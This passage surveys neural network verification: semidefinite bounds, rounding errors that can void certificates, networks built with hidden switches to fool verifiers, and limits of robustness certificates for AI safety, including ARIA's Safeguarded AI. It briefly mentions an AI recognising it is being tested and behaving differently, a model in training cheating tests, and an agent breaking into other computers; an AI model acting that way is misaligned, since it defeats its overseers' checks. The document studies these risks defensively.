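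Standard linear bound propagation handles balls poorly because it relaxes each neuron over its own range, as if the values filled a box. The corners of a box around an n-dimensional ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so the factor is about 55.

An SDP has variables for squares, so it can express the ball directly as x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1. For the two-unit network, this makes the semidefinite bound exact:

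| Permitted inputs | Intervals | Triangle | SDP | True maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square: each input between −1 and 1 | 4 | 3 | 2.41 | 2 |
| Disc: x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1 | 2.83 | 2.41 | 2 | 2 |

On the disc, z₁² + z₂² is at most 2, compared with 4 on the square. The calculation that gave 2.41 for the square therefore gives ½(2 + 2) = 2 for the disc.

### Semidefinite methods after SDP-FO

One line of work kept using interior-point solvers but made the problems smaller. The layer-based method of Batten and colleagues replaces the large matrix P with a smaller matrix for each pair of neighbouring layers and requires these matrices to match where they overlap. It also adds the upper side of each triangle as a constraint.

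*Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (Boyer, Rambour and colleagues, 2026) reran this method on two nine-layer MNIST networks with 100 and 200 units per layer. It proved 41 of 96 images safe at a radius of 0.026 on the narrower network and 56 of 100 at 0.015 on the wider one. On the wider network, it took about 15 minutes per image, compared with 13.6 hours for the original SDP (averaged over 30 images). A later version adds constraints made by multiplying pairs of known inequalities. With 10% of these constraints, it verified the same number of images but took 7 to 13 times as long.

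Boyer and colleagues also combined all the wrong labels into one SDP instead of solving a separate problem for each. This raised the count on the wider network to 71 but lowered it to 25 on the narrower one, where the new method also removes neurons and relaxes some constraints. The benefit is clearest with many classes. On a CIFAR-100 network, at a radius of only 0.001 (about a quarter of one brightness step), the method proved 121 of 139 images safe, averaging 35 minutes each. The layer-based method needed 20 hours for the one image it was tested on.

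The low-rank solver of Chiu and Zhang gives very tight bounds on small networks. In tests by Chiu and colleagues, it verified 53% of images on a fully connected MNIST network for perturbations within a Euclidean radius of 1, while an attack left 54% correctly classified. It took about 18 minutes per image and was too slow for the other eight networks in the comparison.

SDP-CROWN gives up some of this tightness for speed. It keeps the slopes from bound propagation and uses a small SDP to improve the constant term. On the disc, the triangle relaxation bounds the output of the two-unit network by x₁ + 1.41. SDP-CROWN lowers this bound to x₁ + 1, which is at most 2. A formula gives the new constant, and the method adds only one multiplier per layer.

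The largest network in the SDP-CROWN tests had 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters. At a Euclidean radius of 8/255, SDP-CROWN verified 63.5% of CIFAR-10 images in an average of 73 seconds each. β-CROWN verified 5%, and the attack left 72.5% correctly classified. Two details make this less impressive than it looks:

- **The perturbation was small.** If an attacker spread it evenly over the image, each value would change by about a seventh of one brightness step.
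- **The training made verification easier.** The researchers had retrained every network to have a small Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast its output can change. Simply multiplying the limits for each layer verified 47.5% of images in about a second.

SDP-CROWN depends on this training because it tracks the region of possible values using ellipsoids aligned with the axes. A weight matrix turns a ball into a tilted ellipsoid, which can be long in some directions and narrow in others. The axis-aligned ellipsoid that encloses it may be far too wide in the narrow directions.

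*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a new version that keeps the tilted shape and adjusts the slopes to fit it. This requires a large matrix to be positive semidefinite, so the researchers replaced that condition with a form of diagonal dominance, as DeepMind had done in 2019. The new form gives each row and column an adjustable weight before comparing the diagonal entry with the others, which makes the condition less restrictive.

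They tested it on networks without Lipschitz training, including two of the CIFAR-10 networks from the SDP-FO experiments. The table shows verified accuracy and the share of images still classified correctly after an attack.

| Network | Euclidean radius | β-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | New version | New version with branch and bound | After attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard training | 0.15 | 29.5% | 42% | 69% | 86.5% | 98% |
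| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.25 | 2.5% | 33% | 90.5% | 96.5% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10, standard training | 8/255 | 24% | 34.5% | 51.5% | 61.5% | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 32/255 | 12.5% | 9% | 39.5% | 49% | 63.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv-4 | 32/255 | 12.5% | 14.5% | 37.5% | 42% | 53% |

Even with branch and bound, the new version took less than a minute per image on average. On CNN-A-Adv, β-CROWN verified 44% of images when the limit applied to each pixel, close to the 50% that survived an attack. The gap was much larger with the Euclidean limit, where it verified 12.5% of images against an upper bound of 63.5%. Semidefinite bounds therefore remain useful for Euclidean perturbations, although β-CROWN has overtaken SDP-FO for limits on each pixel.

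### Three causes of a loose bound

A bound may be loose because of the relaxation, an unfinished search for multipliers or poor intermediate bounds. Some of the experiments let readers tell these causes apart.

The relaxation alone accounts for a loss of at least 29 percentage points on the barrier study's network with one hidden layer. Interval arithmetic gives exact limits for the network's hidden units, and the researchers solved the LP to optimality, so neither step contributes to the loss. The LP verified 39.9% of images, while the mixed-integer solver proved at least 69.2% safe.

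In *(DNN)^2*'s tests on random networks with two inputs, the plain SDP's bounds also became steadily looser relative to the exact answers as the networks got wider or deeper. The doubly non-negative relaxation was exact in all but two of the tests, but nobody knows whether this would hold for large trained networks.

On PGD-NN, SDP-FO came close to the interior-point solver's bound, so incomplete optimisation explained little of its looseness there. Dathathri and colleagues concluded that optimisation was usually not the main difficulty on small networks, but they could not make the same comparison on the convolutional networks.

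Poor intermediate bounds are one source of lost tightness. Better intermediate bounds explained most of SDP-FO's lead over the older solver on PGD-NN. Loose bounds in one layer also loosen the bounds in every later layer, so the loss tends to grow with depth.

Semidefinite methods cannot easily correct this. CNN-A has about 10,000 activations, and each would need two problems solved, one for its upper bound and one for its lower bound. At SDP-FO's maximum of three hours per problem, a single image could take 60,000 GPU-hours, or nearly seven years on one GPU. Full SDP verifiers therefore usually take their intermediate bounds from faster but looser methods. SDP-CROWN, however, is fast enough to tighten the bounds at every layer.

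These causes can combine as networks grow. SDP-FO left a larger share of images undecided on CNN-B-Adv than on the smaller CNN-A-Mix, but nobody has measured how much of the difference came from each cause or from differences in how the networks were trained.

### How do these networks compare with language models?

The VGG-16 image classifier in the 2026 competition has 138 million parameters. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion, about 1,300 times as many as VGG-16 and about 70,000 times as many as the largest network in the SDP-CROWN tests. Some later models are even larger.

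Architecture may matter as much as size. GPT-3 is a transformer, and α,β-CROWN left many of the 2026 competition's problems unsettled even on very small vision transformers.

Dathathri and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that SDP-FO could not handle the leading models of the time. They thought it could be useful for smaller networks that run safety-critical systems, such as learned controllers on embedded hardware.

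## Does a proof about the network hold for the program that runs?

Most verifiers prove statements about a network that computes with exact real numbers. The program that runs rounds the result of almost every operation, and so does the verifier. A certificate can therefore be wrong because of rounding errors in the verifier, or because the program behaves differently from the exact network. Researchers have demonstrated both problems, mainly with inputs or networks that they designed to cause them.

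### Why the order of additions matters

Computers usually store real numbers in floating-point form, which keeps about 7 decimal digits in 32-bit arithmetic and 16 in 64-bit arithmetic. After each operation, the computer rounds the result to a number it can store, so the order of operations can change the answer. In 64-bit arithmetic,

(10¹⁷ − 10¹⁷) + 1 = 1, but (10¹⁷ + 1) − 10¹⁷ = 0

The second sum loses the 1 because the numbers that the computer can store near 10¹⁷ are 16 apart.

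A neuron may add up thousands of products, in an order that depends on the software and hardware. *TAO* (2025), which presents a protocol for checking that someone ran a network correctly, lists reasons why outputs vary: processors add numbers in parallel, software merges several operations into one, and schedulers change the order of the work. Some libraries always give the same result, but they are slower.

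Rounding can also break a property that holds in exact arithmetic. The activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never falls as x rises, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that its 32-bit version sometimes falls. A correct proof that the exact network's output never falls as an input rises could therefore fail to hold for the program.

### Rounding in a dual bound

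Rounding errors in the final evaluation of the bound can make it invalid, but rounding errors in the search for multipliers cannot, because weak duality gives a valid bound for any multipliers.

In the two-unit network, setting both multipliers to −1/2 gives a bound of 3. If the search instead stops one 32-bit step away, at about −0.49999997, the exact bound is about 3.00000006. The next 32-bit number after 3 is about 3.00000024, so the verifier rounds the bound down to 3 and certifies that the output never exceeds 3. That is true, since the real maximum is 2, but the calculation does not prove it.

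Rounding errors can build up in a larger network. If a computer adds 10,000 numbers of size about 1 one after another, the standard worst-case limit on the error is about 6 in 32-bit arithmetic and 0.00000001 in 64-bit arithmetic. The actual error is usually much smaller because most rounding errors cancel. Rounding also affects intermediate bounds. If it makes an upper bound slightly too low, the relaxation leaves out values that the network can produce.

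### Rounding in an eigenvalue bound

SDP-FO uses the smallest eigenvalue e of a matrix to correct its multipliers κ. If the computed e is too close to zero, the correction is too small and the bound may be invalid.

For the two-unit network with λ = 0.5 and κ = 0, the bound is 1 − 2.5e, where e is the eigenvalue estimate. The true eigenvalue of −1.12 gives 3.81. A poor estimate of −0.3 would give 1.75, which is below the true maximum of 2, so the certificate would be false.

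In a large network, a tiny error in the eigenvalue e can produce a much larger error in the bound. On CNN-A-Mix, the average Lanczos error in the bound is 0.14, which corresponds to an eigenvalue error of less than 0.00003.

Dathathri and colleagues removed the Lanczos error by finishing with a full eigendecomposition. But that routine also rounds its results, as does the code that computes the matrix entries, so the certificate is still not strictly a proof. In 64-bit arithmetic, the remaining error should be tiny. A solver could account for it by subtracting a proven bound on the error from e before making the correction. The 2019 semidefinite method would be easier to make rigorous, because checking diagonal dominance requires only sums of absolute values.

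### Inputs that contradict a verifier

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested MIPVerify, a complete verifier that uses a mixed-integer solver. They trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 without planting any weakness in them, and then searched for inputs in three steps:

1. Darken a test image until the verifier only just certifies it as robust.
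2. Use the verifier to find the permitted change that brings the correct label's lead closest to zero.
3. Make random changes of up to 0.0000002 to the pixels of that input, and keep those that reduce the lead.

They ran this search on 32 images from each dataset, with five ways of computing the network's convolutions. The table shows for how many of the 32 images the search found a misclassified input that the verifier had ruled out.

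| Implementation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, cuDNN library | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd algorithm | 7 | 25 |

The search contradicted the verifier in 82 of 320 cases. The Winograd algorithm, which is faster but has larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of them.

CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones, because its bound was too loose to certify such narrow cases. To get a false certificate from CROWN, Jia and Rinard had to build a special network. One of its neurons stays just below its switching point in exact arithmetic, but rounding errors can activate it and change the predicted label.

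### Networks built to mislead a verifier

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, caused much larger errors by making a neuron add a huge number, its negative and 1. The deployed network adds the 1 last and gets 1, but MIPVerify's solvers effectively lost the 1 and got 0, so the verifier missed half of the network's behaviour. All three solvers failed this way on all 8,500 variants of the simplest design.

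The researchers then used this neuron as a hidden switch in an MNIST classifier. When the top-left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the switch moves the predicted label up by one. A perturbation within the radius of 0.1 can trigger the switch on any image, so the true robust accuracy was 0%. MIPVerify reported a verified accuracy of 95.62%, the same as for the original classifier.

A weight of 10¹⁷ is easy to spot, but an attacker can spread it over many layers. With 50 extra layers, the typical weight was between 2 and 3, and the attack still nearly always worked.

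An attacker can also exploit the deployed program instead of the verifier. In 2025, researchers constructed classifiers that behave as verified in some computing environments but swap their two classes in another. Perfect arithmetic in the verifier would not prevent this, because the proof about the exact network is already correct. The researchers reported that such networks provably mislead every sound verifier they knew of.

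### Rounding outwards and leaving a margin

A verifier can guard against rounding errors in its own calculations by rounding every upper limit up and every lower limit down. In the earlier example, it would report 3.00000024 instead of 3, so it would not certify that the output is at most 3. This loosens the bound slightly and requires control over how each operation rounds. To cover the deployed program too, the limits must account for how that program computes. Jia and Rinard warn that switching to the Winograd algorithm or a less precise number format can invalidate the guarantee.

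PyRAT's developers describe it as sound for floating-point arithmetic on CPUs. They don't make the same claim for GPUs, which PyRAT uses for larger networks. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses floating-point soundness for certificates based on a limit on how fast a network's output can change.

Adding a safety margin takes less work. A user could verify a radius of 0.1 but claim only 0.09999, or require the correct label to lead by some minimum amount. Jia and Rinard object that this guarantees nothing without a proven limit on the rounding error. An attacker can also multiply all the scores by a large number, which enlarges the rounding errors along with the lead.

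Zombori and colleagues propose changing every weight at random by up to one part in a billion before verification. This noise breaks the exact cancellation their attack relies on. In about half the cases, it also permanently disables the hidden switch. In one case where the switch still worked, the verifier exposed it on 98.3% of test images. The defence takes almost no computation, although a user may have to repeat the verification with fresh noise. It targets only this kind of attack.

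Quantisation removes the problem by restricting weights and activations to multiples of fixed step sizes. Every exact sum is then a multiple of a known amount. If the rounding error is always less than half that amount, the program can recover the exact sum by rounding to the nearest multiple. However, the user has to run a quantised network, and Jia and Rinard note that researchers have studied robust training for such networks much less.

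### Proofs that another program can check

Verifiers also contain ordinary software bugs. According to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), verifying a mature verifier's code directly is close to infeasible. Instead, the verifier can produce a proof that a much simpler program can check.

For linear constraints, such a proof is a list of multipliers. Suppose we want to show that the two-unit network's output cannot reach 3.5. The triangle relaxation, the input limit and the assumption that the output does reach 3.5 give four inequalities:

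- a₁ − (x₁ + x₂)/2 ≤ 1
- a₂ − (x₁ − x₂)/2 ≤ 1
- x₁ ≤ 1
- −a₁ − a₂ ≤ −3.5

Adding the inequalities gives 0 ≤ −0.5, which is impossible. The multipliers here are all 1, so a checker only has to do the addition. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution.

A checker that works with exact fractions avoids rounding. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that such a checker's running time grows only in proportion to the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the fractions. According to *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025), a proof that a system of inequalities in d unknowns has no solution never needs more than d + 1 of the inequalities.

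Branch and bound needs such a proof for every case it settles, so a complete proof can be extremely large. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents methods for removing unnecessary steps from these proofs. The best method made the proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, while adding 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time.

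Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, produces proofs of this kind. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic. Researchers have since built a separate checker and formally proved it correct. NeuralSAT's developers have also worked on generating and checking proofs, and Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. Even a correctly checked proof covers only the exact network, so it does not rule out attacks on the deployed program.

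### What competition penalties can catch

In the 2026 competition, one wrong answer cancelled the points from 15 correct ones. A tool therefore gained points on average by giving any answer with more than a 15 in 16 chance (about 94%) of being right, even if it had no proof.

The organisers also usually don't know the correct answer, so they penalise a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (2024) identifies this as a general weakness of verification benchmarks, and SoundnessBench addresses it by planting counterexamples. The competition's SAT ReLU benchmark instead builds networks from 100 logic puzzles with known answers, half of them solvable.

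Rounding also complicates the scoring of verification competitions. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the input limits by a small amount, so one tool could correctly prove a specification while another received credit for a counterexample to it. The 2026 rules require the input to satisfy the limits exactly. If the output violates the specification only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that reported the counterexample still earns points, but the counterexample does not count against tools that reported a proof.

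In the main track, the organisers counted one wrong answer or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN, 58 for nnenum, 94 for NeuralSAT, and none for PyRAT or Vibecheck. Agate had 955, at least partly because a last-minute bug spoiled its counterexamples. These totals do not separate rounding errors from other mistakes.

An unsound tool can still have few answers counted as wrong. SobolBox estimates the range of a network's outputs from samples, and its developer acknowledges that its "proofs" are unsound. It still received credit for 204 of them, and only two of its answers counted as wrong. The vision transformer benchmark is especially poor at exposing false proofs, because its designers removed most cases in which an attack had found a counterexample. ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances in that benchmark, and any false ones were unlikely to be caught.

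### How often does rounding matter for ordinary networks?

Rounding probably changes very few verdicts when nobody has chosen the network or image to exploit it. Jia and Rinard had to darken each image until its certificate was about to fail, and the largest lead their search overcame was 0.00032. If the smallest leads on certified images were spread evenly between 0 and 1, only about one image in 3,000 would have a lead that small.

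Zombori and colleagues' noise test also suggests that ordinary verdicts are stable. They changed the weights of the original MNIST classifier by up to one part in a million, about 17 times the largest rounding error in a single 32-bit weight, and MIPVerify's verdict stayed the same for every test image. With changes of up to 0.1%, verified accuracy moved by only 0.01 percentage points. But they tested only one network and did not cover lower-precision formats such as bfloat16, where rounding can change each number by up to 0.4%.

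Tighter verifiers are more exposed to rounding errors, because they can certify cases with almost no margin. For a network from a trusted source, recomputing the final bound in 64-bit arithmetic and requiring a small margin would probably be enough. If the supplier might be hostile, the verifier has to model the arithmetic of the program that will run.

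## Did certificates for small perturbations address the safety concerns behind the research?

The certificates addressed only a small part of those concerns. The DeepMind researchers wanted to rule out rare but serious failures in systems that act in the real world. Most of their certificates prove only that small changes to a particular input cannot change a network's answer. Critics pointed out that real attackers have easier options, and that for many tasks nobody can write down what correct behaviour is. These objections matter less for small controllers, because engineers can often state what a controller must do. A British programme that once aimed for much broader guarantees about AI now concentrates on proofs about the software that AI systems write.

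### What the researchers wanted to prevent

In 2018, DeepMind's safety researchers started a blog with the post *Building safe artificial intelligence*, in which Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini divided technical AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance (Vika, 2018, *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*). These roughly mean stating what a system should do, keeping it reliable under attack or in new conditions, and checking and controlling it in use. Verification needs a specification, has mostly dealt with robustness, and provides one kind of assurance.

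In a 2019 post originally titled *Towards Robust and Verified AI*, Kohli and colleagues describe their verification group's aims. They define a bug as any behaviour inconsistent with a system's specification. Their examples of specifications include safety constraints that prevent catastrophic failures, as well as robustness to small perturbations. They argue that even very small failure probabilities are unacceptable in autonomous systems, because a single mistake may have large consequences.

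Some of the failures that worried the DeepMind researchers involved no attacker. For example, agents that matched human performance on average at finding a goal in three-dimensional mazes failed completely in some surprisingly simple mazes. Random testing almost never produced such mazes. A search for the worst cases took minutes to find failures that would otherwise have taken days.

The technical papers state similar aims. Dathathri and colleagues write that networks in safety-critical uses must behave as expected under all circumstances, and give the example of a robot that should never enter certain unsafe states. Qin and colleagues hoped for general-purpose systems that could take training data and a specification written in a high-level language, then produce an accurate model that satisfies the specification.

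Kohli and colleagues treated small perturbations as only part of the problem. They called them "an excellent testbed" and wanted to move on to properties that matter directly in the real world. Verification was also just one part of DeepMind's safety work. According to 80,000 Hours, which interviewed Kohli, other researchers there were studying agents' incentives, unwanted side effects and ways to model rewards.

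### What a certificate proves

Suppose that a network correctly labels a test image s as "cat". A certificate with radius ε proves that

score(cat) > score(j) for every other label j, whenever |xᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel i

A certificate covers one network, one image and one perturbation radius, so it does not extend to a second photograph of the same object. A user could run the verifier on a new image, but without knowing the correct label, the user would learn only that the network's answer is stable under small perturbations, and that answer could still be wrong.

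Qin and colleagues wrote that they would ideally verify a specification for all "reasonable" inputs, but that it is hard to define a reasonable input even for a network that classifies handwritten digits. They settled for a "weaker verification" for inputs near test examples, assuming that inputs close to a valid example are also reasonable.

These regions are tiny. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so a box that lets each one change by up to 8/255 contains at most about one part in 10³⁶⁹⁴ of the space of possible images. This fraction is misleadingly small because most of that space is meaningless noise, but the box also leaves out almost every real photograph.

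Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks*, call local robustness "a useful but limited guarantee" for this reason. Extending it to every possible input would be impossible, because a classifier that gives more than one answer has to switch between them somewhere. They suggest a probabilistic property instead. If x and x′ are random inputs no more than r apart, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

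‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ k‖x − x′‖

In other words, the output rarely changes more than k times as much as the input. In the two-unit network, the output is 2x₁ when both units are active, so it can change twice as much as the input, and the inequality fails for some pairs of inputs when k = 1.5. But if the inputs are spread evenly over the square, the inequality holds for about 88% of pairs that are very close together.

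To apply this to images, Mangal and colleagues use a generative model, a network that turns random codes into realistic images. They take a box of codes, bound the set of images the model can produce from it, and bound how fast the classifier's output can change over those images. If that rate is at most k, the probability of the box counts towards the guarantee. They implemented this step but only sketched the full search for a proof. The guarantee also depends on how well the generative model represents the images the classifier will receive in use.

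### Would a real attacker make small changes?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found no compelling example of a real system whose attackers would have to make undetectable changes to an image they had not chosen. In the cases they took from other papers or knew from practice, the attacker had more freedom and often an easier method.

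| Attacker's goal | What the attacker must preserve | Easier method |
|---|---|---|
| Make a self-driving car miss a stop sign | Nothing about the sign | Knock it over or put a bag over it |
| Stream a boxing match past a copyright filter | Viewers' enjoyment of the match | Crop the video or film a television screen |
| Get malware past a detector | The program's harmful function | Rewrite or encrypt the code |
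| Avoid a traffic camera's ticket | A plate that looks normal to police | Use a spray that overexposes the photograph |

Knocking over a stop sign requires no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with a missing sign whether or not its classifier is robust.

An attacker can even succeed without altering any images, by submitting ordinary ones until the network gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Robust training often makes it easier because it lowers accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, the usual seven-layer network misclassifies 8.7% of unaltered images after standard training and 18.4% after training with CC-Dist for a radius of 2/255, so the certified network is about twice as vulnerable to this attack.

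Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often attackers appear and what they do. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which one robustly trained model was preferable to an undefended one only if a particular kind of attacker appeared at least 7.1% of the time. For CC-Dist, accuracy under attack at 2/255 is at least 64.4%, compared with 12.8% for an ordinary network that Gowal and colleagues tested. By our rough calculation, CC-Dist makes fewer mistakes overall once attackers who stay within that radius alter more than about 16% of the images. The threshold is approximate because the calculation uses two ordinary networks with different architectures.

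Gilmer and colleagues also tested a well-known MNIST defence that nobody had broken within its intended limit of 0.3 per pixel. They left each digit intact and changed the background pixels freely, which reduced the network's accuracy to 0%. A norm ball large enough to include these images would also contain images of other digits, so no accurate classifier could be certified on it. A small norm ball also excludes some subtle changes. Moving a white digit on a black background by one pixel changes some pixels along its edge from black to white, although a person might not notice.

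This is a limitation of norm balls more than of the verification methods. The background attack defines a box in which digit pixels are fixed and background pixels can take any value, and the 2018 dual method accepts such boxes. But the bounds usually loosen as the input ranges widen, so a useful proof would be much harder to obtain. Another option, suggested by Dathathri and colleagues' work on image decoders, is to use a generative model to describe realistic changes, such as changes in lighting.

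Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of both this critique and the SDP-FO paper, had helped introduce the norm-ball test. According to Gilmer and colleagues, he and his co-authors intended it as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped its solutions would carry over to other problems. By 2018, the best solutions involved training directly for the test and did not seem to carry over.

The toy problem did make progress measurable, and it showed why proofs were needed. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that proved weaker than first reported when other researchers attacked them more effectively. Apart from rounding errors, no later attack can overturn a certificate within its radius. In 2017, the cleverhans blog had noted that attacks were enough to expose the flaws in existing models, but predicted that researchers would need proofs to assess better defences.

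### When nobody can write the specification

Mangal, Nori and Orso, in *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, raise the more basic difficulty that people use neural networks for exactly the tasks whose correct behaviour they cannot specify. If programmers could define which arrangements of pixels show a cat, they might not need a network to recognise one.

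One answer is to verify partial specifications. Mangal and colleagues mention robustness, fairness and privacy, and the DeepMind group added physical laws and the meaning of labels. A proof that a network meets one of these specifications rules out one kind of error, but the network can still be wrong in other ways.

Another answer is to specify the behaviour of the whole system. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work showing that researchers can formalise the safety of a self-driving car even when they cannot formalise correct object detection. The requirement might be that the car never hits anyone, which doesn't require defining what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. But the proof must then cover what the car does when its vision system makes a mistake, and it needs a model of the road and the people on it.

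Kohli and colleagues proposed a third answer, in which systems start from partial human specifications and learn the rest from feedback. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even unlimited data usually fit more than one set of goals, and that learned goals are often hard for people to interpret. They add that a measure that tracks harm well in ordinary situations may stop doing so once a capable system optimises for it.

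Whether this difficulty is new is disputed. *Why we should focus on robustness in AI safety*, an issue of the Alignment Newsletter, compares advanced AI with traffic lights. Mistakes in either can be extremely harmful, but engineers can probably write down the safety rules for traffic lights. The newsletter acknowledges that Kohli saw learned specifications as a key research area, but it treats the lack of a formal specification as a different kind of problem from those engineers have faced before. The DeepMind experiments cannot settle this question because the researchers wrote each specification before running the verifier.

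### Where the methods fit best

Most of the objections are weaker for the small safety-critical controllers that Dathathri and colleagues had in mind. A controller may have only a few inputs, such as distances and speeds, so a specification can cover the whole operating range instead of small regions around test examples. Engineers can often state the requirement, and the networks are small enough to verify.

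The examples so far, from Reluplex's collision-avoidance networks to the cruise-control problems in the 2026 competition, are prototypes and test problems. They show that verifiers can handle some networks of this kind, but they are not evidence that manufacturers rely on the proofs.

A proof about a controller, even a complete one, does not cover the rest of the vehicle. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool, PropCheck, to verify that the landing software would not fail because of its own bugs. The proof did not cover the landing itself or a fault in the computer's circuits. Dickson reports that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software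 would lower the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

Developers of self-driving cars use formal methods to check properties of the onboard models, but those models only approximate the road, and no car comes with a proof that it will not crash. Dickson still expects verification to help make cars and drones safer.

### Guarantees about the world

Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a way to extend guarantees from a network's outputs to their consequences. Their 17 authors include Clark Barrett, who co-authored Reluplex, and Christian Szegedy, who helped to discover adversarial examples. A "guaranteed safe" system in their sense has three parts:

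- **A world model** describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- **A safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not.

The DeepMind verifiers correspond to the third part of the framework proposed by Dalrymple and colleagues, who note that a verifier without a world model can only check relations between inputs and outputs. Such a check can't establish whether a chatbot's advice is harmful, because that depends on what happens after someone follows it.

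One argument for proofs is that tests can miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A more capable system might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

The guarantee is only as good as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most p at each step, a plan that is provably safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

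(1 − p)ⁿ

With an error probability of 0.1% per step, the guaranteed probability of staying safe falls to 37% after 1,000 steps. The real probability may be higher, since an error in the model doesn't necessarily cause harm, but the proof cannot establish that.

Dickson argues that adequate models are out of reach for the most serious threats. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require predicting its effects on the human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Anyone given a proof about a DNA synthesis machine would also have to check that the physical machine is the one the proof describes.

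A commenter on Dickson's post objects that this misrepresents the proposal. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest synthesis machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens, a much narrower property. The objection is fair, since checking a sequence against a list does not require a simulated body. But the guarantee would not cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list. Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

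Supporters of formal verification differ over how much to promise. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark proposed making artificial general intelligence illegal unless it comes with quantitative safety bounds. As a small example of what might be possible, he described extracting the algorithm from a network that had learned to add numbers, rewriting it as ordinary code and proving the code correct. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supports formal verification as one of several approaches but thinks many papers substantially over-claim.

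### Language models and the code they write

Large language models are much harder to verify than the image classifiers in DeepMind's experiments. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) studied transformers, the architecture behind language models, but only one-layer versions that lacked many of the usual components and whose task was to return the largest number in a short list.

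Gross and colleagues wanted to prove a lower bound on the share of lists that a model gets right. One way is to run the model on every possible list, but there are already about 17 million lists of four numbers between 1 and 64. They therefore studied how each model worked inside in order to shorten the proof, and better understanding did lead to shorter proofs. The main obstacle was that each simplification left small errors with no clear pattern. The proof had to assume the worst case for each error, and the errors compounded. Interval arithmetic has a similar weakness in deep image classifiers. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace worst-case guarantees with estimates for typical cases.

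Safeguarded AI, a programme directed by Dalrymple at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), shows how the broader hopes have changed. ARIA set it up to demonstrate AI systems that work under mathematical safety guarantees, and hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple writes that the programme stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for this purpose because general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities.

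In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan from May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme moved £18 million into tools that help AI agents write formally verified software and other checkable designs. Its first area of application is cybersecurity.

When an AI writes software and a proof that the software meets its specification, the neural network itself needs no proof. Programmers can often specify what a piece of software should do, and a small, trusted program can check the proof however the AI found it. Dalrymple adds that such a checker would be harder for a model in training to cheat than a set of tests, because the proof must cover every case.

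The plan still includes neural networks. Ammann writes that proving directly that a neural controller keeps a power grid stable may be intractable. The plan is therefore to have AI search for certificates, such as Lyapunov functions, that are much easier to check than to find. Neural network verifiers already solve similar stability problems on a small scale.

A certificate for small input changes would not rule out an AI agent breaking into other computers. A proof based on a world model might rule it out, but only if the world model's assumptions were true. If it assumed an isolated test environment, and a configuration error connected that environment to the internet, the proof would no longer apply. ARIA's leading candidate for a first demonstration is a formally verified firewall, which could limit what a system can reach however its underlying AI model behaves, though someone would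 still have to configure the firewall correctly.
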